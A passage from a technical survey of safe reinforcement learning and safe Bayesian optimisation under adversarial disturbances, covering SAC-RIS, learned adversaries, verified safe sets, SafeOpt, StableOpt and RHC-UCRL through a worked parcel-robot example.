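The true safety value is not the only function that satisfies the recursion. Setting V to −5 in every cell also works, because the smaller of h(x) and −5 is always −5. An algorithm could settle on that answer and reject a corridor that is perfectly safe. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{ h(x), max_u min_a V(x′) }.

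Each pass over the states now shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate functions to at most γ times its previous size. Only one function satisfies the new equation, and repeated passes converge to it from any starting guess.

Discounting can make the computed safe set include states that are already lost. The discounted value mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the worst future margin, so it can be too high but never too low. Suppose that in the corridor with two-cell gusts, a fallen robot stays at the bottom. With γ = 0.9, cell 5 gets a value of about +0.31 and is classified as safe, although the robot falls on the fifth step. With γ = 0.99, all ten cells correctly get negative values, but in a corridor of 20 cells the far end would again be classified as safe. Li and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as γ approaches 1, and assume in the rest of the paper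 that γ is close enough.

### From policy iteration to three networks

Policy iteration finds the set by alternating two steps. The first calculates the safety value of the current policy against the worst adversary for that policy. The second changes the policy to choose, in each state, the action with the best worst-case result.

With one-cell gusts and γ = 0.99, the wind eventually drives a robot that always stands still over the edge, so every cell has a negative value, from −0.99 in cell 1 to −0.47 in cell 10. The values rise with distance from the drop, so the second step selects "move away" everywhere. The new policy can hold cell 1 and every cell above it, so one round finds the whole set. Without the discount, every cell would have a value of −1 and all actions would tie in the second step. The proof shows that, with finitely many states and actions, no state's value falls from one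 round to the next and the values converge to the best attainable.

A real machine has continuous states, so three neural networks replace the table:

- The safety value network estimates Q(x, u, a), the worst future margin after control *u* and disturbance *a* in state *x*.
- The protagonist network chooses controls that raise this estimate.
- The adversary network chooses disturbances that lower it.

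The simulator records what happens when controls and disturbances act together. Training then adjusts the value network so that its output moves closer to the right-hand side of the discounted recursion.

The protagonist only tries to stay far from the limits, so in the corridor it would retreat to the far end and never deliver a parcel. The full algorithm, SAC-RIS, adds a task policy that maximises reward using any action for which Q stays at or above zero. A penalty weight enforces this condition and grows when it is violated. But a single weight applies to the average Q over many recorded states, so a wide margin in one state can offset a negative value in another.

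The same group's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single weight with a network that can weight each state separately. It also trains two adversaries, one to break the constraint and one to reduce the reward. A gust towards the ledge endangers the parcel robot, while a steady headwind only delays it, and training against one prepares it poorly for the other.

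### Results with and without the adversary

Li and colleagues first tried a problem with a known answer. A point moves along a line, and its position and speed must both stay between −2 and 2. The controller can accelerate it by up to 1 and the adversary by up to 0.5. A point moving at a speed of 1 needs a distance of 0.5 to stop without the adversary and 1.0 with it. The learned boundaries closely matched the exact ones in both cases.

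They then compared SAC-RIS with two baselines on two simulated tasks. A cart had to reach a target quickly while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians of upright, and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane had to trace a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. The adversary acted through the same forces as the controller, at half the strength. One baseline, SAC-Lagrangian, limits an expected cost, as in a CMDP. The other, Reachable Actor-Critic, learns an invariant set but assumes there are no disturbances.

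Under attack, both baselines substantially violated the constraints. Their rewards also dropped, especially on the cart task, where a violation means the pole falls. SAC-RIS learned policies with high reward and no violations. Without the adversary, it still had no violations and received about as much reward as the baselines, so the extra caution reduced reward only slightly on these tasks.

The attacker in this comparison was the adversary that had trained alongside SAC-RIS, the winning policy, and the baselines had never faced it. The comparison did not include a harder test, which would freeze the finished policy and train a new adversary against it from scratch.

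The algorithm violated the constraints during training. Li and colleagues describe the violations as considerable and conclude that the algorithm is unsuitable for learning directly on a deployed machine. Exploration remains unsafe under this method, but it takes place in simulation, where violations do no damage.

### How strong is a learned adversary?

In a finite table, a computer can find the worst disturbance by checking every option. A network searches for it by following gradients, and may stop at a disturbance that is worse than its close neighbours but not the worst overall. If the adversary is too weak, the safety value is too high and the safe set is too large. The discount produces errors in the same direction.

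Another weakness of SAC-RIS is that its adversary network receives only the state, although the recursion lets the adversary see the control before it responds. The network also trains against the protagonist rather than the task policy. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a bridge three cells wide, with a drop on either side, and the wind can push it one cell left or right. The protagonist stands still, so both pushes are equally harmful, and the network may settle on pushing right. If the task policy then steps left, the safety check assumes a push to the right, which would return the robot to the middle. It therefore approves the step, even though a push to the left would send the robot off the bridge.

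Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, identify this weakness and train the adversary differently. Their adversary receives the proposed control as an input and trains against controllers saved from many separate training runs. They also replace the last-moment override with a gradual limit on how fast the worst-case safety value may fall, similar to the limit in a control barrier function.

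This filter was tested on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, far too many for a grid-based method. The adversary could push anywhere on the robot's torso with up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with the new filter, 38% with a filter that switched to a fallback policy at the last moment, and 16% with no filter. However, the attacker was the same network that the new filter used to predict the worst push, so the filter's predictions in effect matched the actual pushes.

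Their pendulum test is stronger evidence. Because the pendulum has only two state variables, they could calculate the worst disturbance against each filter numerically, and all 20 runs that started near the edge of the learned set stayed safe. For the network version, their guarantee covers only disturbance policies close to the learned one, and they recommend separate verification after training.

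An opponent from outside the simulator is an even better test. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four-legged robots play a touchdown game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained a safety filter against an adversary, then trained the playing policy with the filter on, and kept it on in deployment. This method beat eight other safe-learning methods in simulation, and they report that a physical robot also played successfully against a human whose tactics it had not met in training. Their theorem requires a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. It also assumes that both players stick to safe policies, so it does not cover an opponent willing to lose by crashing.

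Researchers disagree about whether to learn the safety value before the task policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* warns that a safety value learned first may suit the task policy poorly, because the two networks learn from different data. Wu and colleagues trained in that order and still got the best results of the methods they compared. Their filter was active while the playing policy learned, which may have kept the robot close to situations the filter already covered.

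### Learning to be unsafe first

In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023) train an adversary that drives the robot, rather than pushing it, and learns to break the safety constraint as much as it can. A safety policy then learns to choose actions that the adversary would be unlikely to choose. Such actions can still be unsafe, since a policy could avoid copying an adversary that drives off the left side of a platform by driving off the right. The training objective therefore also favours states from which the adversary could do less damage.

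In deployment, the adversary's value network estimates the cost that would follow if the robot took its proposed action and the adversary then took over. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the safety policy acts instead. The safety value of Li and colleagues instead measures whether the best controller can survive the worst disturbance. A car beside a cliff may be safe with a careful driver, but an adversary at the wheel could send it over in a second. The threshold therefore sets how close the robot may go to a hazard, and designers choose it by testing in each environment.

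The theory assumes that the adversary is optimal and that every state has an action leading to a safe neighbouring state. The second assumption leaves out the hardest cases, such as a quadrotor just above the floor that is falling too fast to stop.

Rahman and colleagues compared the method with seven others in environments including a maze and two navigation tasks, while an attacker replaced some of the robot's actions with random or deliberately harmful ones. Their method was the most robust. They report average safety above 75%, even when the test environment's dynamics varied ten times as much as in training. But this score is the share of the maximum episode length that passes before the first constraint violation, so a robot that fell off a ledge three quarters of the way through every episode would still score 75%.

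### Verifying the learned set

A computer can also check a trained network exhaustively. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) verify that every state the network labels safe satisfies the constraint, and that one step from it under a fixed backup policy leads to a state also labeled safe. If both conditions hold everywhere, the backup policy can never leave the set of states labeled safe.

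The verifier is slow, so training should remove as many errors as possible before it runs. Clement and colleagues divide the state space into boxes, find those likely to contain errors, and retrain the network on samples from them. For a model race car, this method produced a verified set in about 29 minutes, while a method that searched for single errors failed to produce one in 150 minutes.

The verified sets leave out some safe states. They contained about 97% of the states from which the backup policy was safe for 100 steps for a pendulum with two state variables, 70% for a robot arm with six, and 45% for a cart and pole with four. In five simulated races with random obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time and the backup policy crashed four times. With the verified filter switching between them, the car never crashed, and the filter overrode the ordinary controller 58% of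 the time on average. A physical model car then passed six obstacles on a track it had not driven before.

The verified model has no disturbance in it, and the guarantee requires that model to match the real car exactly under the backup policy. The set is therefore invariant but not robustly invariant. Other work from 2026 deals with disturbances:

- *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, gives a condition that a verifier can check and that keeps a set invariant under every disturbance within a bound.
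- *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) starts from a small region that is already known to be safe under disturbances and uses verification to enlarge it.
- Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train controllers on examples that break a robustness condition and verify them afterwards. Their certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a conventional method based on matrix inequalities.

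### What a frozen policy gives up

Both the training and the proofs are based on a model, and the deployed machine may differ from it. Suppose a worn wheel on the corridor robot sometimes fails to turn. If this happens in cell 1 during a gust, the robot falls. A learner could detect the fault in cell 8 and stay further from the drop, but a frozen policy will keep using cell 1.

One defence is to treat the simulator's errors as part of the disturbance the adversary is allowed to apply. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot jumps a 25 cm gap, and the simulated adversary can push it with up to 30 newtons, partly to allow for differences between the simulator and the real robot. This works only for errors whose effects such a push could reproduce.

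A frozen policy also cannot become less cautious after deployment. If the real corridor has no wind, a policy trained for one-cell gusts will still not step towards the drop from cell 2, however many calm days pass. The advantage is that an adversary gains nothing by staying quiet at first, as it could against a quadrotor that shrinks its disturbance bound in calm weather.

A designer could freeze only the safety filter and let the task policy keep learning behind it, as Fisac and colleagues did in their first flight with a safe region computed on a grid. This would restore exploration after deployment, but the learned safe set would need to be more accurate. Training with a weak adversary or a low discount factor tends to make that set too large, and an exploring policy may spend a lot of time at its boundary, as the quadrotor did.

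## Tuning a system by trial when its settings can be perturbed

In many deployed machines, the control rule keeps its form and a learning algorithm adjusts only a few numbers in it, such as how sharply a robot steers back towards its path. A choice of those numbers is called a setting, and each trial is a complete run of the real machine with one setting. Runs take time and wear out the machine, so engineers often use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses its predictions and uncertainties to pick the next setting. Standard Bayesian optimisation may pick a setting that wrecks the machine.

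For the parcel robot, the setting is the delay between passing a marker on the platform and braking. A longer delay means faster deliveries. The safety measure *g* is the smallest gap between the wheels and the ledge during the run, in metres, and it must not fall below zero. The robot cruises at 2 m/s at most, so each extra second of delay can reduce the gap by at most 2 m. This gives a smoothness constant like the one Bıyık and colleagues assumed, usually called a Lipschitz constant, of *L* = 2. An adversary might tamper with the robot's clock, making the robot brake slightly earlier or later than the setting specifies. The adversary might also control some of the conditions, for example by loading the robot with heavier parcels.

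### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

Sui and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015 for machines that face no adversary. It defined safety as a minimum level of performance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to several safety measures that can be separate from performance. The method needs no model of how the machine moves, only a known safe setting to start from, which may perform poorly. Each round has five steps.

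1. The Gaussian process gives every setting an interval for its performance and for each safety measure. The algorithm keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so the bounds never loosen.
2. The algorithm enlarges the certified set. A new setting a′ joins if, for every safety measure, some setting *a* already in the set satisfies l(a) − L|a − a′| ≥ 0, where *l* is the lower bound on that measure.
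3. Within the certified set, it finds the settings that could enlarge the set further if a measurement came out at the upper bound.
4. It also finds the settings that could still be the best, meaning that their upper bound on performance is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
5. From these two groups it picks the setting with the widest interval, runs the machine, and adds the measurements to the data.

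Suppose the gap at the current delay is between 0.6 and 0.8 m. The lower bound certifies every delay within 0.6/2 = 0.3 seconds of the current one. If the gap were 0.8 m, the certified range would reach 0.4 seconds, so another trial at this delay could enlarge the set. Suppose also that the best lower bound on performance anywhere in the set is 22 deliveries an hour. A delay that gives between 20 and 24 could still be the best, but one that gives between 17 and 21 could not. Early on, the widest intervals are usually at the edge of the certified set, so the algorithm mostly explores. Later it alternates between exploring and refining the best settings.

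The published algorithm loops without a stopping rule, but its theorem suggests one. The user chooses an accuracy and can stop once the certified set no longer grows and every interval in the two groups is narrower than the chosen value. The theorem guarantees that this takes a finite number of trials, though halving the value at least quadruples the number of trials the proof requires. The algorithm then recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound on performance, which is close to the best setting that a chain of certified steps can reach from the start. If a better delay lies beyond a range of unsafe ones, the algorithm never finds it.

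With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the sequence is safe. The proof holds even if an adversary designed the safety function, as long as the function stays within the assumed limit on its roughness and doesn't change between trials. The proof doesn't cover an adversary that changes the setting after the algorithm chooses it and before the trial runs.

### Flights with two definitions of safety

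Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a commercial quadrotor, using overhead cameras to measure its position. In the first test, the algorithm adjusted two gains of a simple controller that had to move the vehicle by one metre. The search range deliberately included gains that were certain to cause a crash. A setting counted as safe if it performed not much worse than the starting controller. In 30 flights, the algorithm found a smooth, fast response and never tried a setting whose performance fell below the safety threshold.

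The second test used a more complex controller and measured performance by average tracking error. When the only safety condition was again a minimum level of performance, the algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings, which reduce tracking error but amplify measurement noise. The quadrotor crashed, and Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped the experiment. They then added a second safety measure that limited the vehicle's rotation to 0.5 radians per second. This time the algorithm stopped expanding its set of settings before it broke the limit. With or without an adversary, the guarantee covers only the dangers that the safety measures describe.

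The flights also used a looser version of the algorithm than the main theorem covers. It used no Lipschitz constant, and its intervals were a fixed two standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Such intervals roughly limit the chance of failure in each trial rather than over all of them. If the chance were 2% per trial, 30 independent trials would include at least one failure about 45% of the time.

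In a further test the quadrotor flew circles, and the team raised the speed from 1 to 1.8 m/s. They treated speed as a context, a condition that the algorithm observes before it picks a setting but does not choose. Results at low speed helped the algorithm certify settings at higher speeds. The team always chose a speed for which the algorithm already had a certified setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could always choose a context for which the algorithm has too little information to certify any setting. Their theorem assumes that this does not happen, and they count the assumption as met if the algorithm halts and asks an expert for help.

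The certified set can also be empty without an adversary. *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* (2023) mentions noisy measurements and overly wide intervals as causes. Its version of SafeOpt then picks the action with the smallest estimated violation, which keeps the system running but without a guarantee of safety. An adversary that controls the conditions could force the system into this fallback repeatedly.

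### Protecting the final setting

Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, consider an adversary that acts after the tuning is finished. The learner recommends a setting *x*, and the adversary then shifts it by up to ε. The best recommendation solves

max_x min_{|δ| ≤ ε} f(x + δ),

where *f* is performance and δ is the shift. Suppose one delay gives 30 deliveries an hour but only 10 if the robot brakes a tenth of a second late, while another gives 25 and never less than 22 within that range. Ordinary tuning picks the first, and the robust criterion picks the second.

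In each round, their algorithm, StableOpt, chooses a setting optimistically and a shift pessimistically. For each setting, it finds the lowest upper bound among the points within reach, and it picks the setting for which this value is highest. It then runs the trial at the point within reach of that setting where the lower bound is lowest. If the chosen delay is 1.0 second and the lower bounds are 24 at 0.9 seconds, 23 at 1.0 and 15 at 1.1, the robot tests 1.1. A good result there is strong evidence that the chosen setting is robust, and a bad one rules it out early. At the end, StableOpt recommends whichever of the settings it chose has the highest worst-case lower bound.

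Bogunovic and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of trials needed to bring worst-case performance within a given accuracy of the best possible. They also prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm, and the two bounds are close for one common family of very smooth functions. The proof of the lower bound uses functions with narrow valleys into which an adversary could push the setting, and any algorithm needs many trials to find these valleys.

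They tested StableOpt on several problems:

- On an artificial function of two variables, the highest point has a value of 20.82, but a shift of up to 0.5 can reduce this to −22.34. The best robust point guarantees −4.33. Over 100 repetitions of 100 trials, StableOpt clearly outperformed four alternatives, which in later rounds recommended points near the fragile peak.
- In a simulated pushing task, a robot had to choose its position and the length of its push so that an object would end up near either of two possible targets. Averaged over 30 pairs of targets, StableOpt did best except in some very early rounds.
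- In a film recommendation task, the algorithm looked for the group of films, out of 80 groups, whose least appealing film suited the user best. Of three methods, only StableOpt found the best group.

The learner applied each shift itself in these tests, so no adversary interfered with the trials. *Noisy-Input Entropy Search for Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization* (2020) states the assumption that the learner knows the settings exactly while it optimises and needs robustness only at deployment.

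StableOpt does not protect the trials themselves. In the test on the artificial function, every algorithm began with ten random settings, and no certified set limited the later choices. On a physical machine, the pessimistic choice of shift would make the trials more dangerous. If *f* were the gap to the ledge, StableOpt would pick a promising delay and then test the nearby delay with the lowest guaranteed gap. SafeOpt, by contrast, protects every trial, but only if the machine runs at exactly the setting the algorithm chose.

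A method described as "safe" may look for a setting that is robust in use without ruling out dangerous trials during tuning. *Robust Entropy Search for Safe Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (Weichert, Kister and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem as StableOpt, in which the learner controls all the parameters during optimisation but some become uncontrollable or hostile in use. Its algorithm picks the trial that should reveal most about the robust optimum, including which conditions are worst for each setting. The algorithm beat StableOpt on nearly all of the paper's artificial test problems, but the paper gives no bound on its regret. Nothing in the algorithm rules out a dangerous trial, and the paper leaves problems with constraints to future work.

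Weichert and colleagues' main practical example is a press that forms a metal sheet while a holder grips it with a force of 200, 300 or 350 kilonewtons. They looked for the friction value that gives the smallest worst-case mismatch between simulation and experiment across the three forces. They call this value a "safe" estimate for simulations in which the holding force is unknown. Each trial was a 12-minute computer simulation, so a bad one could not cause physical damage.

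### Requiring both kinds of protection

A machine that an adversary can disturb during tuning needs a stricter rule. It may try setting *a* only if

min_{|δ| ≤ ε} l(a + δ) ≥ 0

for every safety measure. In words, the lower bound must stay acceptable under every shift within the budget. If the adversary controls a condition instead of the setting, the minimum is over all the values that condition can take. The known safe setting at the start must meet the same standard, so one calm test run is not enough to establish it.

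Applied to the robot, the smoothness argument shows what this rule costs. A tested delay with a lower bound of 0.6 m certifies delays within 0.3 seconds when there is no adversary. Now let the adversary shift the braking time by up to 0.1 seconds. If the robot tries a delay 0.3 seconds longer, it may actually brake 0.4 seconds later, and at 2 m/s it could end up 0.2 m beyond the ledge. The certified distance therefore falls to

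0.6/2 − 0.1 = 0.2 seconds.

A delay with a lower bound of 0.2 m certifies a distance of 0.2/2 − 0.1 = 0. The robot may repeat that delay but may not use it to justify trying a new one. If the bound is below 0.2 m, the robot may not even repeat the delay.

The loss accumulates over a series of trials. Suppose the robot cruises at 1 m/s, but the designer knows only that it can't exceed 2 m/s. The starting gap is 0.6 m, each gap is measured exactly, and each trial uses the longest certified delay. The adversary could shift the braking time but never does. The table gives the longest certified delay, in seconds beyond the starting delay.

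| After trial | No adversary allowed for | Shift of up to 0.1 s allowed for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 |

When the adversary is accounted for, exploration stops at a delay of 0.4 seconds, where the gap is 0.2 m. Delays of up to 0.5 seconds would be safe, since a further 0.1 seconds would bring the robot exactly to the ledge. The certificate doesn't cover these longer delays because it allows for the gap shrinking at 2 m/s. Even though the adversary does nothing, the maximum delay is reduced by 0.1 seconds because of the real threat and by another 0.1 seconds because the rate at which the gap shrinks is unknown.

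Measurement error can halt exploration earlier. If the predicted gap is 0.4 m but could be wrong by 0.2 m, the lower bound is 0.2 m and no new delay qualifies. Repeated trials at the same delay might reduce the error to 0.05 m, which would raise the lower bound to 0.35 m and certify another 0.075 seconds of delay.

Repetition helps only if the robot records when it actually brakes. If the adversary can hide the shift, it can make the robot brake early in every trial, so that the measured gap is up to 0.2 m larger than it would be at the chosen delay, and then make the robot brake late when a longer delay is tested. Averaging does not remove this error, because it always has the same direction. The designer must therefore subtract the shift twice, so a measured gap of 0.6 m certifies only 0.6/2 − 0.2 = 0.1 seconds. In the series of trials above, exploration would halt at 0.2 seconds.

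*Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization for Arbitrary Uncertain Inputs* (2023) studies trials in which the setting shifts before each measurement and the learner never finds out its exact value, a problem the paper describes as common in robotics and process control. The shifts are random, however, and the goal is a high average result, so a setting that meets this goal may still be unsafe under the worst shift.

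### Methods that solve part of the problem

No method in preprints up to September 2026 seems to enforce the combined rule on every trial. The closest ones solve either the trial half or the outcome half of the problem.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, keep trials safe when measurement errors are occasionally very large or vary in size between settings. Most safe methods assume better-behaved noise. Tokmak et al. prove that their method is safe with high probability and use it to tune a controller for a simulated robot arm. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) covers safety measures that the learner can estimate but never observe directly. Both papers deal with uncertainty about a trial's result, whereas a perturbation changes which setting the machine runs.

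Two papers address the outcome of tuning. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) seeks acceptable performance over a broad range of shifts instead of the best performance under one fixed limit on their size. This suits a designer who does not know exactly how large a shift the adversary can cause. *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) protects the result when outside conditions follow a different probability distribution from the one the learner expected. Neither method restricts the search to settings certified as safe.

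The safety half of a combined proof looks achievable. SafeOpt's intervals hold for all settings at once, so if the lower bound is acceptable at every point the adversary can reach, the run is safe wherever the adversary moves it, provided the machine records the true setting. Progress is harder to guarantee. SafeOpt's proof depends on testing the most uncertain setting among its candidates, but an adversary could shift each trial back towards settings the robot already knows well, so that the robot stays safe but learns very little. Berkenkamp and colleagues face a milder form of this problem with contexts, which arrive in an order the algorithm doesn't control, so the number of trials in their guarantee has to depend on that order.

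### When nobody knows the smoothness constant

The calculation for the robot depends on L = 2, and engineers rarely know such a number. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) write in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* that the need to know L limited the practical use of SafeOpt. As with Bıyık and colleagues' constant, the guarantee no longer holds if the value is too low. If the robot could reach 4 m/s, a delay 0.2 seconds longer plus a shift of 0.1 could leave it 0.6 m beyond the ledge.

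Setting *L* too high reduces the certified distance by a larger proportion when there is an adversary. Suppose a cautious designer doubles *L* from 2 to 4. Without an adversary, the distance certified by a gap of 0.6 m halves, from 0.3 to 0.15 seconds. If an adversary can shift the setting by 0.1 seconds, the distance falls by three quarters, from 0.2 to 0.05 seconds, and exploration halts at a gap of 0.4 m instead of 0.2 m.

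One response is to drop the constant. The version that Berkenkamp and colleagues tested in flight certifies a setting if the Gaussian process's lower bound there is acceptable. The proof of safety still holds, but the proof that the algorithm explores every reachable setting does not. Zagorowska and colleagues build on this version and replace its search over a grid of settings with a series of optimisation problems. In trials without an adversary, on an industrial positioning system with sub-micrometre precision, their method tracked 30% better than an earlier safe learning algorithm and needed a seventh of the computation of exhaustive search.

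This reply makes the assumption part of the Gaussian process. The user must specify how large the function's values are likely to be and over what distance they change, and the ratio of these two numbers implies a probable Lipschitz constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix both numbers before the first flight, because fitting them during the search can produce intervals that miss the true function. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) gives a formula for the width of the intervals in which every term is easy to compute from the data except the roughness bound *B*, which must be assumed. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, cites earlier work that reported safety violations when the Gaussian process had the wrong settings.

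The same review describes the opposite reply, Fiedler and colleagues' LoSBO ("Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation"), which bases safety on a known upper limit for the Lipschitz constant. The two replies rest on different assumptions, and which one an engineer can defend probably depends on the machine. The parcel robot's top speed gives a limit directly, but a limit is harder to set for a steering gain, because a small increase can turn a stable response into a growing oscillation and no single physical quantity indicates how abruptly that happens.

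The constant, like the adversary's budget, is better based on physics than on trials, because an adversary that can shift the settings undetected can also make the gap appear to change more slowly than it does.

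## Learning unknown dynamics against an opponent: the RHC-UCRL algorithm

Safe tuning treats each run as one measurement, but some opponents act at every step of a run. When a car merges into a busy lane, an aggressive move may provoke the driver behind to block it, and hesitation may prompt others to close the gap. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) uses this example to motivate RHC-UCRL, an algorithm that learns how two players' actions change the state and tries to stay within a safety limit against the worst-case opponent.

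The next state is

s_{h+1} = f(s_h, a_h, ā_h) + ω_h,

where *h* is the step, *a* is the learner's action, *ā* is the opponent's action and ω is random noise. The learner does not know *f*. It does know how to score each step, with a reward and a safety score that both lie between 0 and 1. Let J_r and J_u be the expected totals of reward and safety over an episode of *H* steps. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

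max_π min_π̄ J_r(π, π̄), subject to min_π̄ J_u(π, π̄) ≥ b,

where π̄ is the opponent's policy and *b* is the safety limit, which stays the same in every episode. The constraint applies to an expected total, as in a CMDP, so it can allow single unsafe steps. The two minima are separate, which means that the opponent who costs the learner most reward need not be the one who endangers it most.

### The predecessor, which had no safety limit

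RHC-UCRL extends RH-UCRL. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) introduced RH-UCRL, which considers only reward. RH-UCRL takes the combination of an optimistic learner and a pessimistic adversary from StableOpt, which Bogunovic also co-developed, and applies it to whole policies instead of single settings.

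The learner fits a model that predicts the next state as μ with uncertainty σ. It treats any dynamics that stay within βσ of the prediction everywhere as plausible, so each plausible next state is μ + ηβσ for some η between −1 and 1. When the parcel robot brakes near a ledge, the optimistic estimate uses the shortest plausible slide (η = −1) and the pessimistic estimate uses the longest (η = 1).

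η can take a different value in each state, so searching for the most favourable plausible model becomes an ordinary control problem with one extra input that does not exist on the real machine. Curi and colleagues call this input "hallucinated", which explains the H in both names. Its influence shrinks as data accumulate and σ falls.

Before each episode, RH-UCRL picks the policy with the best return against its worst opponent, under the most favourable plausible model. It then picks the opponent that does the most damage to that policy under the least favourable plausible model, and runs both on the real system. After the last episode, it outputs the policy with the highest pessimistic estimate of return.

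Pessimism makes the opponent explore too. Curi and colleagues compared RH-UCRL with a variant whose opponent chose its attacks using the model's average prediction. In a pendulum task where the opponent could set the pendulum's mass, that opponent soon settled on a small mass and never changed it, so the learner trained only for that mass and did poorly with others.

They evaluated the algorithms on six simulated robots by freezing each finished policy and training a new adversary against it for 200 episodes, a test that Li and colleagues' comparison did not include. RH-UCRL clearly had the best worst-case returns and was the only algorithm to find a robust policy for keeping a pendulum upright. Two competitors had learned to balance the pendulum with an adversary present during training, but failed against the new one.

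### Adding the safety limit

RHC-UCRL replaces the reward with a penalised score,

J_r − λ[b − J_u]₊,

where [x]₊ is *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise. A policy that meets the safety limit pays no penalty, and one that misses it pays λ for each unit of shortfall. Each episode then goes through five steps.

1. Reset the system to a fixed starting state.
2. Run the learner's policy and the opponent's policy together for *H* steps, and record the states, both players' actions, the rewards and the safety scores.
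3. Refit the model and its uncertainty.
4. Pick the learner's next policy, which is the one with the highest penalised score against its worst opponent, using optimistic estimates of both reward and safety.
5. Pick the opponent's next policy, which is the one that gives the learner's new policy its lowest penalised score, using pessimistic estimates of both.

The fourth step is optimistic about safety, which is unusual for a method meant for safety-critical systems. Let the parcel robot's safety score be the number of steps, out of ten, that it spends at least 0.2 m from the ledge, with a lower limit of 8. Suppose the data so far are consistent with anything from 5 to 9.5 safe steps on the short route against its worst opponent. The optimistic estimate is 9.5, so the route incurs no penalty and the robot tries it. If the true figure is 7, the robot falls short by 1. Once the data have narrowed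 the range to between 6.5 and 7.5, the optimistic estimate is 7.5, which is 0.5 below the limit. At λ = 30 the penalty is 15 points, more than the ten points of reward available in the episode, so the robot drops the route.

Vignola and colleagues' algorithm would have rejected the route at the start, but it needs an initial safe policy. RHC-UCRL doesn't need one, and it learns about safety partly by breaking the limit.

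### Why a weighted sum misses the dangerous opponent

The usual CMDP technique of adding a weighted safety score to the reward can hide a violation when there is an opponent. Suppose a policy meets one of two opponents, and its safety score must be at least 2.

| | Opponent A | Opponent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 6 |
| Safety | 5 | 1 |
| Reward + 0.5 × safety | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Reward − 30 × shortfall | 2 | −24 |

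An adversary that minimises the weighted sum picks A. The policy has a safety score of 5 against A, so it appears safe, and the violation under B goes unnoticed. With the penalty on shortfall, A scores 2 and B scores −24, so the adversary picks B.

A weight above 1 on the safety score would also have led the adversary to B. But the algorithm raises the weight only when it detects a violation. With A as the opponent, the observed safety score is well above the limit, so the algorithm lowers the weight.

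The penalty can also miss violations if λ is small compared with the difference in reward. If B's safety score were 1.9, the shortfall of 0.1 would reduce B's score by 3 points at λ = 30. B would then score 3, and the adversary would pick A. At this λ, the adversary would pick A for any shortfall under B smaller than 4/30, or about 0.13.

Calculating the two worst cases separately avoids the mistake in the table but does not make the weighted sum reliable. In an ordinary CMDP, under mild conditions, some weight gives an unconstrained problem with the same best value as the constrained one, a property called strong duality. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small counterexample showing that strong duality can fail when the dynamics are uncertain.

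A hypothetical guard robot earns a reward point for each step at its post and a safety point for each step at an inspection station. From the post it can stay or set out for the station, and setting out fails with a probability *p* between 0.25 and 0.75. From the station it always returns to the post. Each step counts half as much as the one before, and the safety total must be at least 0.1. The worst *p* is 0.25 for reward, because the robot then leaves its post more often, and 0.75 for safety.

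By Ma and colleagues' formulas, the best policy sets out 42% of the time and earns a reward of 1.727 in the worst case. No weight leads to this policy. Below a weight of about 2.45, the weighted sum is highest if the robot never sets out, which breaks the limit. Above that weight, the sum is highest if the robot always sets out, which wastes reward. The best value the weights give is 1.755, which no permitted policy achieves. If *p* were known, reward and safety would always add up to 2, because the robot is at one place or the other at every step. All policies, including the best one, would then tie at a weight of 1, and the gap between the best policy's reward and the value the weights give would vanish.

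With a gap of this kind, the standard argument that an algorithm with adjustable weights will succeed no longer holds, so RHC-UCRL uses a fixed penalty. Ma and colleagues note that the gap does not prove that every such algorithm will fail.

### What the theorem bounds

Ganguly and colleagues prove their guarantee under three main assumptions:

- The dynamics, both players' policies, the reward, the safety score and the model's uncertainty are all smooth, in the sense that a small change in the input causes at most a proportional change in the output.
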